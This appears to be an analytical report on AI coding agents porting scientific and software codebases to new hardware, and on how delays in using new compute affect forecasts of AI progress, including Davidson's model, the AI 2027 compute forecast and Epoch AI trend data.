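Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year, some 33 times as long as the agents took. The agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. But getting the new version to users took longer than the port. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switched to it on 17 June, about five weeks after the port was finished. The blogger Willison (2026) found signs of the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code, and noted on 19 July that Bun's latest standard release was still the one from 12 May. The team spent some of those weeks on other improvements, not just on checking the port.

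Few scientific programs have tests like Bun's. Bun also still ran on ordinary processors, so the agents did not have to divide its work among thousands of GPU threads or reduce the amount of data it moved.

### Four scientific programs

Early research on agents used much smaller pieces of code. *From Legacy Fortran to Portable Kokkos* (2025) describes a group of agents that translate single Fortran routines into C++, then build, run, test and tune them. *LLM-Assisted Translation of Legacy FORTRAN Codes to C++* (2025) also dealt with functions and small programs, according to *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues, 2026).

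Koldunov's team used Claude Code to port FESOM2, a model of the ocean and sea ice. Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro (2026), in *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent*, used the same tool on NICAM, a model of the global atmosphere. Both teams moved their programs to Kokkos, a C++ library that lets one version of a program run on ordinary processors and on GPUs from several makers. Sadr, Lanti and colleagues (2026), in *ORB5X*, also moved to Kokkos, using several agents to port a simulation of the plasma in fusion experiments. Hoshino, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting of a 250,000+ Line Legacy Weather Simulation Code*, kept the storm model CReSS in Fortran and had an agent adapt its loops for GPUs.

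| Program | Task | How the team judged correctness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FESOM2 | 74,000 lines of Fortran to C, then to C++ for GPUs | compared five simulated years with the original | sea-surface temperature differed by 0.006 °C |
| NICAM | 140,000 lines of Fortran to C++ | compared 100 ten-day simulations from each version | the two sets varied by similar amounts |
| CReSS | GPU versions of 162 loops in a 260,000-line program | compared each loop's output with the original, then ran a typhoon simulation | all 162 accepted, five after closer examination |
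| ORB5X | a whole Fortran program to C++ | kept a change only if agreement with the original did not get worse | almost exact agreement in three test cases |

The FESOM2 team changed code on 17 days, ten for the C version and seven for the C++ version. The NICAM port took 23 days of agent work, at a list price of about $5,600. The 23 days leave out staff time, which the team did not record, and days spent only on human review or on running the supercomputer. Even so, the total compares well with the several person-months that Dannert's team needed to port parts of one program in 2013.

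These results do not give a success rate for agents, because each team chose one program and kept working until the port passed, and a team that gives up is less likely to publish. The FESOM2 port followed a failed attempt in which small "improvements" to the original code had built up. One replaced a table of values with a formula that gave numbers of the wrong size. For the second attempt, the team told the agent to translate line by line and improve nothing, so that any difference from the original had to be a mistake.

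The ports also cover only parts of their programs. The full FESOM2 has about 269,000 lines, and the ported version cannot yet save its state and restart, which long simulations require. The CReSS team ported 162 of 387 parallel sections, the ones its typhoon simulation used. The agents benefited from earlier human work. NICAM and ORB5 already had instructions in the code for running loops on GPUs, and CReSS had similar ones for ordinary multicore processors. Programs with earlier GPU versions had also been the easiest to move to Frontier.

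### Making the code fast

A correct port can still be slow. When FESOM2 first ran on GPUs, a GPU node took 3.8 times as long as an ordinary node. The calculations took about 7% of each time step, and copying data between the processor and the GPU took most of the rest. The same problem had spoiled the port of the fusion program GENE. The agent changed FESOM2 to keep the data on the GPUs, which cut a time step on four nodes from 16.3 to 2.7 seconds. Rearranging the data and the main loops then cut it to 1.27 seconds. After these changes, a GPU node was 1.6 to 3.7 times as fast as an ordinary one on the most detailed grids.

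Moving the finished program to other machines was much easier. Koldunov and colleagues needed less than a day for each of three more supercomputers, including one with AMD's GPUs. Much of this ease came from Kokkos, a library that people had developed over many years, and the later machines were also similar to the first. But if agents can move many old programs to such a library, those programs may need far less rewriting for the next generation of GPUs.

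The speed of the NICAM port also depended on the chip. The port ran 1.71 times as fast as the earlier GPU version when both used the same Nvidia chip, but only 1.54 times as fast when the port used an AMD chip with better specifications. The team thought part of the shortfall might be due to reusing settings chosen for Nvidia's hardware.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a more direct test of how well agents speed up code. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model. The new model's task is to make the program as fast as possible while ensuring that it still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

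Anthropic designed this test and measured its own models on it. The company warns against reading the 52x as a real gain in training speed, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting program is. A program that uses 1% of a chip's speed could become up to 100 times as fast without doing less arithmetic. Large training runs may already use about 40%, the figure Pilz's team assumed, so they could become at most 2.5 times as fast this way. The rise from 3x to 52x is still good evidence that the models improved, since they all started from the same code.

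Agents may also be able to improve on code written by specialists. *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting* (2026) reports optimisations that improved on expert-written versions and met specified correctness requirements, but the test covered only two functions of Geant4, a large program that simulates particles passing through matter.

### Checking the science

In the FESOM2 team's most time-consuming mistake, the agent set a constant that keeps the calculation stable to 10^-9 instead of 0.1. The error made almost no difference at the short time step used for quick tests. At the normal time step, it made the simulation unstable in the central Arctic, but only after about 110 simulated days. The agent had also relied on a code comment that gave the wrong value, which hid the cause for several working sessions.

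Shorter checks would miss an error that develops so slowly. The CReSS team's full simulation covered 30 minutes of weather, and the team accepted the port if the highest and lowest pressure disturbances were within one part in 10,000 of the original's. This test may be enough to catch faults in a storm model's main calculations, but it provides little evidence about longer forecasts.

For NICAM, the team also had to allow for chaos, since tiny rounding differences make two correct simulations of the weather drift apart. It ran each version 100 times, changing the starting temperatures by no more than a ten-billionth of a degree. For each of 59 quantities, including measures of energy and mass, it calculated

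z = (x − m) / s

where x is the value in one run, and m and s are the average and standard deviation across the original version's runs. In both versions, 95.3% of the values of z lay between −2 and 2. The port therefore differed from the original about as much as the original's own runs differed from each other. Ten-day runs cannot rule out a slower error like the one in FESOM2.

Agents did speed up part of this checking. To test one loop of CReSS separately, somebody has to find all the variables it uses, save their values from a real simulation and write a small program that replays them. Hoshino and colleagues considered this extremely laborious to do by hand for a large program, and had the agent do it for all 162 loops. The FESOM2 agent built similar tools, including one that found the first step at which the port's results differed from the original's.

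Deciding what a difference in results meant was harder to hand over to the agent. In five CReSS loops, small differences in arithmetic led to larger differences in the results, sometimes because a value crossed a threshold and the program took a different path. The agent could detect these cases, but the team reported them to the developers of CReSS.

A faster agent does not shorten the simulations themselves, which also take time. FESOM2's developers want at least one to two simulated years per day for long runs on detailed grids. At that speed, a comparison covering five simulated years takes two and a half to five days, and the team has to repeat it after finding a serious fault.

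### Human review and access to machines

The NICAM agent wrote code faster than the team could inspect it. Ren and colleagues said the two main constraints on progress were human review and the usage limits of their Claude subscription. Of the 797 instructions they gave the agent, 355 concerned the port itself and 442, or 55%, concerned reviewing, revising and verifying it. The number of instructions is a rough measure of the time spent, and the team thought it had been more cautious than necessary because this was its first such project.

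Companies have had the same problem. Anthropic says human review became a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code with Claude. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a long-term study of one company, is named after the problem. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. In a retrospective test, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. That is useful because people had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would have missed the other two thirds. Sumner could rely heavily on automated review because Bun's tests provided a separate check, while a climate scientist with few tests has more reason to read the code.

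Agents also cannot give a research group access to a new machine. They can port a program on older GPUs before the new machine is ready, but the final tests and tuning require the new hardware. Only selected teams got early access to Frontier's hardware. Faster porting could help a group win computing time when reviewers consider its plans for using GPUs, as they did for Titan. But if many more groups port their programs, they will compete for the same hours.

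### How much time faster coding saves

Amdahl's law applies to a porting project as well as to a program. Suppose a port takes 24 months by hand, 16 for coding and 8 for validation. This split is an assumption, since none of the four teams measured one. If agents make the coding ten times as fast and validation still takes 8 months, the port takes 16/10 + 8 = 9.6 months. The project is only 2.5 times as fast, and even instant coding would leave the 8 months of validation.

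The result depends heavily on the split and on whether agents speed up validation too:

| Coding and validation by hand | Coding ten times as fast | Validation also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 4 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 16 and 8 months | 9.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 8 and 16 months | 16.8 months | 8.8 months |

A saving of this size can decide whether a port is worth starting. Jaguar's XT5 version lasted 40 months, so a port that doubled a program's speed had to take less than 20 months to produce any extra science. A 24-month port would have taken too long, but a 9.6-month port would have left 30.4 months to run the faster program. In that time it could have done about 61 months of the old program's work, about 50% more than without the port.

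Many groups would never have started a port by hand. Sumner writes that his team would not have rewritten Bun without agents, because it could not stop other work for a year. Without an agent, a research group in that position would keep running the old program on whatever machines still suit it.

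## What the lag does to forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters often predict AI progress from the growth of computing power, so they have to assume how soon developers can use new machines. In 1998 Bostrom allowed up to ten years for AI researchers to get hardware as fast as the best supercomputers. The best-known forecasts of the 2020s allow far less, and some leave out the wait for a new data centre altogether. This omission matters most if computing power is growing very fast, and matters little if developers already have enough hardware and lack only the right software.

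### Delays in Cotra's and Davidson's models

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, forecast when developers could obtain enough compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, her model estimates how much compute the training would take with the network designs of 2020. It then forecasts hardware prices and spending, which determine the size of the largest training run, and improvements in algorithms, which lower the compute required each year. The forecast date is the year in which the largest training run is large enough to meet that requirement.

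Tom Davidson extended this approach in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. His model estimates when companies will train AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he defines as AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. It uses Cotra's range for the compute required, raised tenfold because his target is harder. A footnote defines the required compute as the amount with which experts in 2020 could have trained AGI, given about two to five years to experiment with it and design the training run.

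The model dates AGI to the moment the largest training run is big enough, without adding those two to five years for researchers to do the experiments. This is reasonable if compute grows slowly, because researchers will have spent years on machines nearly as large. But if training compute grows 5x a year, the largest run used only 1/25 as much compute two years earlier and about 1/3,000 as much five years earlier. If experience with smaller machines didn't help at all, Davidson's median date would move from 2043 to between 2045 and 2048. The true effect is probably smaller, since developers learn a good deal from small experiments.

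Davidson's model does include one hardware delay, the year a new chip design takes to reach production. That year is an average over designs that existing factories can make and designs that need new factories. The new chips then take months or years longer to provide much of the world's computing power, because the model adds each year's production to the stock of older chips. It has no separate delay for assembling chips into a supercomputer. Davidson agreed with a reader that longer delays would make software matter more relative to hardware. Developers can run a better algorithm on the chips they already have, but they must wait for factories to make a better chip.

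The missing delay would have the largest effect in the last years before AGI, when AI systems speed up chip design. In the median simulation, ten years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 3.1 years. One year before, it doubles every 0.3 years. If developers took a year to build a data centre, then at the slower rate their hardware would provide 80% as much computing power per dollar as the latest hardware. If the faster rate lasted the whole year, it would provide only 10% as much.

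Davidson's model left out the time needed to deploy AI in AI research, move people to other work and gather data. To allow for these delays, he used his judgement to add about 30% to the model's estimate of the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His median rose only from 2.9 to 3 years, because he also saw a higher chance of a sudden jump in capabilities. The 80th percentile rose from 7.6 to 10 years.

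These figures describe what AI could do, and ordinary use would come later. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, expected deployment to spread from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks in about ten years. He expected much shorter delays within AI research, where there are fewer regulations and companies have a strong reason to use their own systems. The short first-use lags at AI companies support this.

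So far, software has been a larger source of forecasting error than hardware delays. A later review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computing power. But they had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to 3.7-fold and 243-fold improvements, a difference of about 66 times. Training compute, which currently grows 3.6x a year, would take more than three years to grow that much, which is much longer than any known first-use lag at an AI company.

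### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) forecast the computing power available in the scenario. He expected the world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, to grow 2.25x a year until the end of 2027. He also expected the leading company's share to rise, so its own compute would grow 3.4x a year.

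Dean estimated the size of each training run by multiplying the world's stock of chips during the run by the company's share and by the fraction of that share used for training. The fictional model Agent-1 trains from July 2025 to February 2026. The world has 18 million H100-equivalents, the company uses 9% of them, and 40% of those, or about 650,000, go to training. They would do about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in eight months at 30% of their rated speed, which is the figure in the forecast.

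This calculation treats chips as usable for training as soon as they are added to the stock. If they took another six months to install and get running, the company would be training with the chips it had half a year earlier. Because the stock grows 3.4x a year, that is 54% as many chips, and Agent-1 would be trained with about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

The largest real training run known in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about an eighth as much compute as Agent-1. At 3.4x a year, that gap equals 1.7 years of growth. This is weak evidence of a lag, because OpenAI and others have not disclosed the compute behind their newest models, and because Dean counted everything the company spends on training as a single run.

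The forecast does include a delay for new kinds of hardware. Chips invented in mid-to-late 2027 come into wide use only in 2028, although by then AI is supposed to have made research 50 times as fast. Most of the scenario's progress in late 2027 therefore comes from software. The scenario's last two models, Agent-3 and Agent-4, are also further-trained versions of a model finished in March 2027. A company can do further training on machines that already work, so these two models depend less on how quickly it can use a new data centre.

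### A constant lag

If capacity grows by a factor g each year and developers use it L years after it first exists, the capacity in use at time t is

U(t) = C(t − L) = C(t) / g^L

where C(t) is the latest capacity. U grows by the same factor g as C, so a constant lag moves every milestone L years later without changing the rate of progress. The share of the latest capacity in use depends on both g and L:

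| Growth a year | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2x | 67% | 45% | 21% |
| 3.4x | 54% | 29% | 9% |
| 5x | 45% | 20% | 4% |

A forecaster should correct for the lag only if the data don't already include it. Epoch AI's figure of 4.4x a year for notable models is based on the models' publication dates, which already include the time it took to build the machines, start using them and train. Someone who extends that trend to 2028 and then adds a year for the lag counts it twice. The correction belongs in forecasts that start from chip production or the opening of data centres, as Dean's does.

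A change in the lag affects growth only while the lag is changing. Suppose the lag falls steadily from twelve months to six over two years. In that time, the capacity in use advances by two and a half years' worth of growth. If available capacity grows 5x a year, the capacity in use grows about 7.5x a year (5 to the power 1.25) during those two years, then returns to 5x. Coding agents could produce a one-off gain of this kind if they shorten the work of adapting software to new chips.

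### A lag that grows with scale

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the wait for new compute grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in spending. If so, the lag lengthens as companies expand, which slows growth permanently.

Let G be the number of powers of ten by which capacity would grow each year if the lag stayed constant. For growth of 2.2x a year, G is log10(2.2), or 0.34, and each further power of ten takes 1/G, or 2.9 years. If the lag also grows by λ years for each power of ten, the next one takes 1/G + λ years. Growth in powers of ten a year is then

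1 / (1/G + λ) = G / (1 + λG)

With λ = 1, a tenfold increase takes 3.9 years instead of 2.9, and growth falls from 2.2x to 1.8x a year. Fast growth suffers more:

| Growth a year with a constant lag | λ = 4 months | λ = 8 months | λ = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2x | 2.0x | 1.9x | 1.8x |
| 3.4x | 2.8x | 2.5x | 2.2x |
| 5x | 3.7x | 3.0x | 2.6x |

If λ is a year, capacity in use can never grow faster than 10x a year, however much companies spend.

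A company could avoid some of this delay by ordering far ahead, for example by starting on a site a thousand times as large as its present one. Epoch AI thought investors would refuse, because such a site would cost at least a thousand times as much and nobody knows what it would earn. It expected investors to prefer paying for a tenfold increase and seeing how much money the resulting products make before deciding on the next. If a site takes longer to build, investors wait longer for that evidence.

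Epoch AI also gave reasons why the effect might be smaller. Better tests of AI systems might show investors what a model will earn before it goes on sale. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and xAI built Colossus in 122 days. A developer can also keep its largest training run growing by devoting a larger share of its compute to training, which Epoch AI thought could sustain growth of 5x a year for another one to two years.

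Slower hardware growth would hold back AI progress by less than the table suggests, because algorithms improve too. Epoch AI estimates, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that training compute has grown 3.6x a year and that algorithms have become 3.0x as efficient each year. Together these increase effective compute about 10.7x a year. With λ = 1, compute grows 2.3x a year and effective compute 6.8x. Davidson's best guess is that AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks. Effective compute would grow by that much in 3.9 years at the faster rate and 4.8 years at the slower one.

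The calculation assumes that software improves at the same rate whatever happens to hardware. But researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and Dean expected experiments to take up 35% of the leading company's compute by the end of 2027. If a shortage of compute slows those experiments, the difference will be more than a year.

### The trillion-dollar cluster

Epoch AI applied its estimate to OpenAI, which it thought had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, an amount growing 2.2x a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth by around 2030. With longer waits, Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would reach that amount around 2035.

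The formula above gives a much shorter delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. At 2.2x a year from mid-2025, this takes 5.3 years, until late 2030. With λ = 1, the delay adds 1.8 years, which moves the date to the second half of 2032.

Epoch AI explains only that the delays "accumulate" as compute grows. Its result follows if OpenAI expands in yearly steps of 2.2x and finishes each step before it begins the next. Each step is 0.34 powers of ten, so it takes 0.34 years longer than the one before. The extra delays over five steps are 0.34, 0.68, 1.03, 1.37 and 1.71 years, a total of 5.1. Five steps bring OpenAI to about $770 billion, which it would reach in 2035 instead of 2030. These dates match the published ones, although Epoch AI may have calculated them differently.

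Epoch AI's article estimates the delay at eight months for each tenfold increase but gives four months as a plausible alternative, so the delay is uncertain even if the method is right.

| Extra wait for each tenfold increase | Delay if projects overlap | Delay if each step waits for the last |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.8 years | 5.1 years |
| 8 months | 1.2 years | 3.4 years |
| 4 months | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |

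Companies overlap their projects. Microsoft was building its Atlanta and Wisconsin data centres at the same time, and OpenAI trained models in the first buildings at Abilene while work continued on the rest. So if waits lengthen by a year for each tenfold increase, 2032 or 2033 is a better estimate than 2035.

There was no clear sign of a slowdown by 2026. The computing power of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. The computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.35x a year, so the cost of the largest site was rising about 2.4x a year, slightly faster than the trend Epoch AI started from. But some sites that opened in 2025 and 2026 had taken two or three years to build. If companies have since become more cautious about new projects, the effect will appear only in sites that open later.

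### Hardware overhang

All these calculations assume that hardware limits progress. The opposite case is a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. Owners could switch their machines to the new software, and many powerful systems would appear almost at once. If the software arrived while hardware was still expensive, the first such systems would be rare.

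Davidson's figures show how large an overhang could be. His best guess is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 FLOP, and running one copy would take 10^16 FLOP/s. Machines that could finish the training in a year would perform about 3 × 10^28 FLOP/s, enough to run 3 trillion copies. Davidson, making some further assumptions, estimates about 10 trillion.

Before they can train AGI, developers could use some of that capacity to let a weaker model work longer on each problem. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times as large. If the same approach works for AI research, developers would not have to wait for the largest training runs. Davidson thought this could easily bring AGI forward by about five years.

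A developer could also use more of the existing chips for training. In 2023 Davidson thought the largest training run's share of the world's computing power could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, though he expected that factor to fall to between 10 and 100 by 2030. In his model, rapid growth in this share is the main reason AI can go from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them in under a year.

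In practice, no developer could quickly claim all those chips, because they belong to many owners, sit in different buildings and include types that need different low-level code. A company can more easily redirect its own chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company machines were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. A company that moved a run onto an entire machine of this kind would immediately get a tenfold increase in computing power, equal to 1.4 years of growth at 5x a year, but it would have to stop the machine's other work, such as serving customers.

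### Reasoning models as a test

The release of the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 offers a partial test of the two views. Developers train reasoning models, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through many intermediate steps before answering. If hardware had been the limit, a new training method would have made little difference until new data centres opened.

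Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many AI tests into one scale. Epoch AI fitted one straight line through the ten non-reasoning models that held the record when released, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another through the 13 reasoning models that held the record when released, up to June 2026. The record rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and by 14 for reasoning models.

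The clearest evidence for an overhang comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, 25 days later. R1 scored 139.7, up from 133.1 for V3. That gain of 6.6 points equals about a year of progress on the non-reasoning line, and DeepSeek could not have built a new data centre between the two releases. By the end of February 2025, less than six months after o1-preview, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also released reasoning models. Few data centres as large as those leading developers now build have gone from bare land to operation that quickly, so all three companies must have relied mainly on machines they already had or were about to receive.

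An overhang explains this jump better than it explains the next two years. Once developers have moved their spare capacity to a new method, progress should return to roughly its earlier rate. Instead, the index kept rising by 14 points a year. This could be because developers moved capacity gradually, starting with small RL runs and building up to very large ones. But by Dean's rough guess, the share of OpenAI's compute used for training after the main run would rise only from 16% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, while its total compute grew 16-fold. If that is about right, most of the growth in RL after the first year ran on new hardware. The spare capacity also ran out fairly soon, since by late 2025 OpenAI had far too few of Nvidia's newest racks to serve its users.

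A shorter lag cannot explain the faster rise either. If the index rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute in use, going from 6 to 14 points a year would require the logarithm of that compute to grow 2.3 times as fast. If the underlying hardware trend stayed the same, the lag would have had to shrink by 1.3 years every year, or by 2.3 years between September 2024 and June 2026. But the known intervals between a machine's opening and its first model are only five to eight months, and even the wider gap between the largest machines and the largest runs amounted to only about two years.

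It is also uncertain whether reasoning models caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated it to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* put progress at about 8 points a year before that month and 15 after. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. A LessWrong forum discussion, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, instead puts the start of METR's faster trend in February or March, and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are on it.

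Part of the disagreement over dates may come from how the trend lines were fitted. Epoch AI's lines for the two kinds of model are 4.7 points apart on the day o1-mini came out. They cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards. A method that requires the two lines to meet, with no jump between them, could date a sudden gain in September several months too early.

The scores of the non-reasoning models themselves are harder to explain this way. The table uses simple differences between pairs of models in Epoch AI's data.

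| Non-reasoning models | Period | Gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | March 2023 to April 2024 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5 | April 2024 to February 2025 | 10.0 | 11.3 |

The 6 points a year for non-reasoning models is therefore the average of a nearly flat year and a fast one that began before OpenAI released o1-preview. The flat year is uncertain, because GPT-4's score could be anywhere from 121 to 130. For simplicity, Epoch AI also classed all but seven of the models released up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, and some of the later ones may have benefited from training similar to that of reasoning models. Still, something other than reasoning models probably contributed to the speedup.

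New hardware might explain the speedup in AI progress. Nvidia's H100 began to provide more than half of the computing power of large AI machines in July 2024, so models trained mostly on it would have started to appear at about the time of the speedup. But the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips has grown steadily since 2019, by about 2.3x a year, and steady growth would not make progress suddenly twice as fast. Better training data or wider use of RL fits the timing at least as well.

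The index may also exaggerate the change if developers trained reasoning models mainly on the kinds of task it contains. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a programming test in which a model has five attempts and no outside tools. RL training had not focused on that kind of task, which may be why progress on it did not speed up. But the test had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real acceleration.

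Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a new statistical method for the index on 4 November 2026, so the exact rates may change. The gain in the 25 days between V3 and R1 is less likely to change, because the two scores' uncertainty ranges do not overlap. The evidence therefore supports an overhang worth about a year of progress in early 2025, but not one large enough to explain two years of faster growth.

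### Observations that would separate the two views

The most direct test would change the hardware and the software separately. AI Impacts' *Research topic* proposed asking a present-day researcher to solve a problem from the 1980s on hardware from that time, and someone who knows only the methods of the 1970s or 1980s to work with modern machines. AI Impacts guessed that each project would take about 2,000 hours. In a cheaper version, a laboratory could train one model with 2026 methods on the chips and compute used for GPT-4, and another with GPT-4's methods on a 2026 machine.

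Data centre openings could provide evidence on whether hardware or software limits AI progress, without any new experiment. If hardware is the limit, a company that opens a much larger machine should pull ahead of its rivals six to eight months later, and the rivals should catch up only when they have machines of similar size. If software is the limit, companies with less hardware should be able to match a new method within months, as DeepSeek did. Outsiders would need to know which machine trained each model, but companies seldom reveal this.

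When xAI rented all of Colossus to Anthropic, the chips were evidently worth more to Anthropic than to xAI. Continued demand for six-year-old chips such as Amazon's A100s suggests that compute is scarce for developers as a group. There could still be an overhang, because owners could move busy chips from less valuable work to a better method when one appears.

A slowdown in hardware growth would also test, though slowly, whether the index depends on compute, algorithms or both. Suppose waits for compute begin to lengthen by a year for each tenfold increase. The index's growth would fall from 14 points a year to about 11 if it depends on both, fall to about 9 if it depends on compute alone, and stay at 14 if it depends on algorithms alone. Epoch AI's trend puts the record at about 170 points at the start of 2027. The 90% range for a record-setting model is 166 to 176, so its lower edge is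 a little under 4 points below the trend. If that margin stayed the same, the record would fall below the range after about nine months of growth at 9 points a year, or about 15 months at 11.
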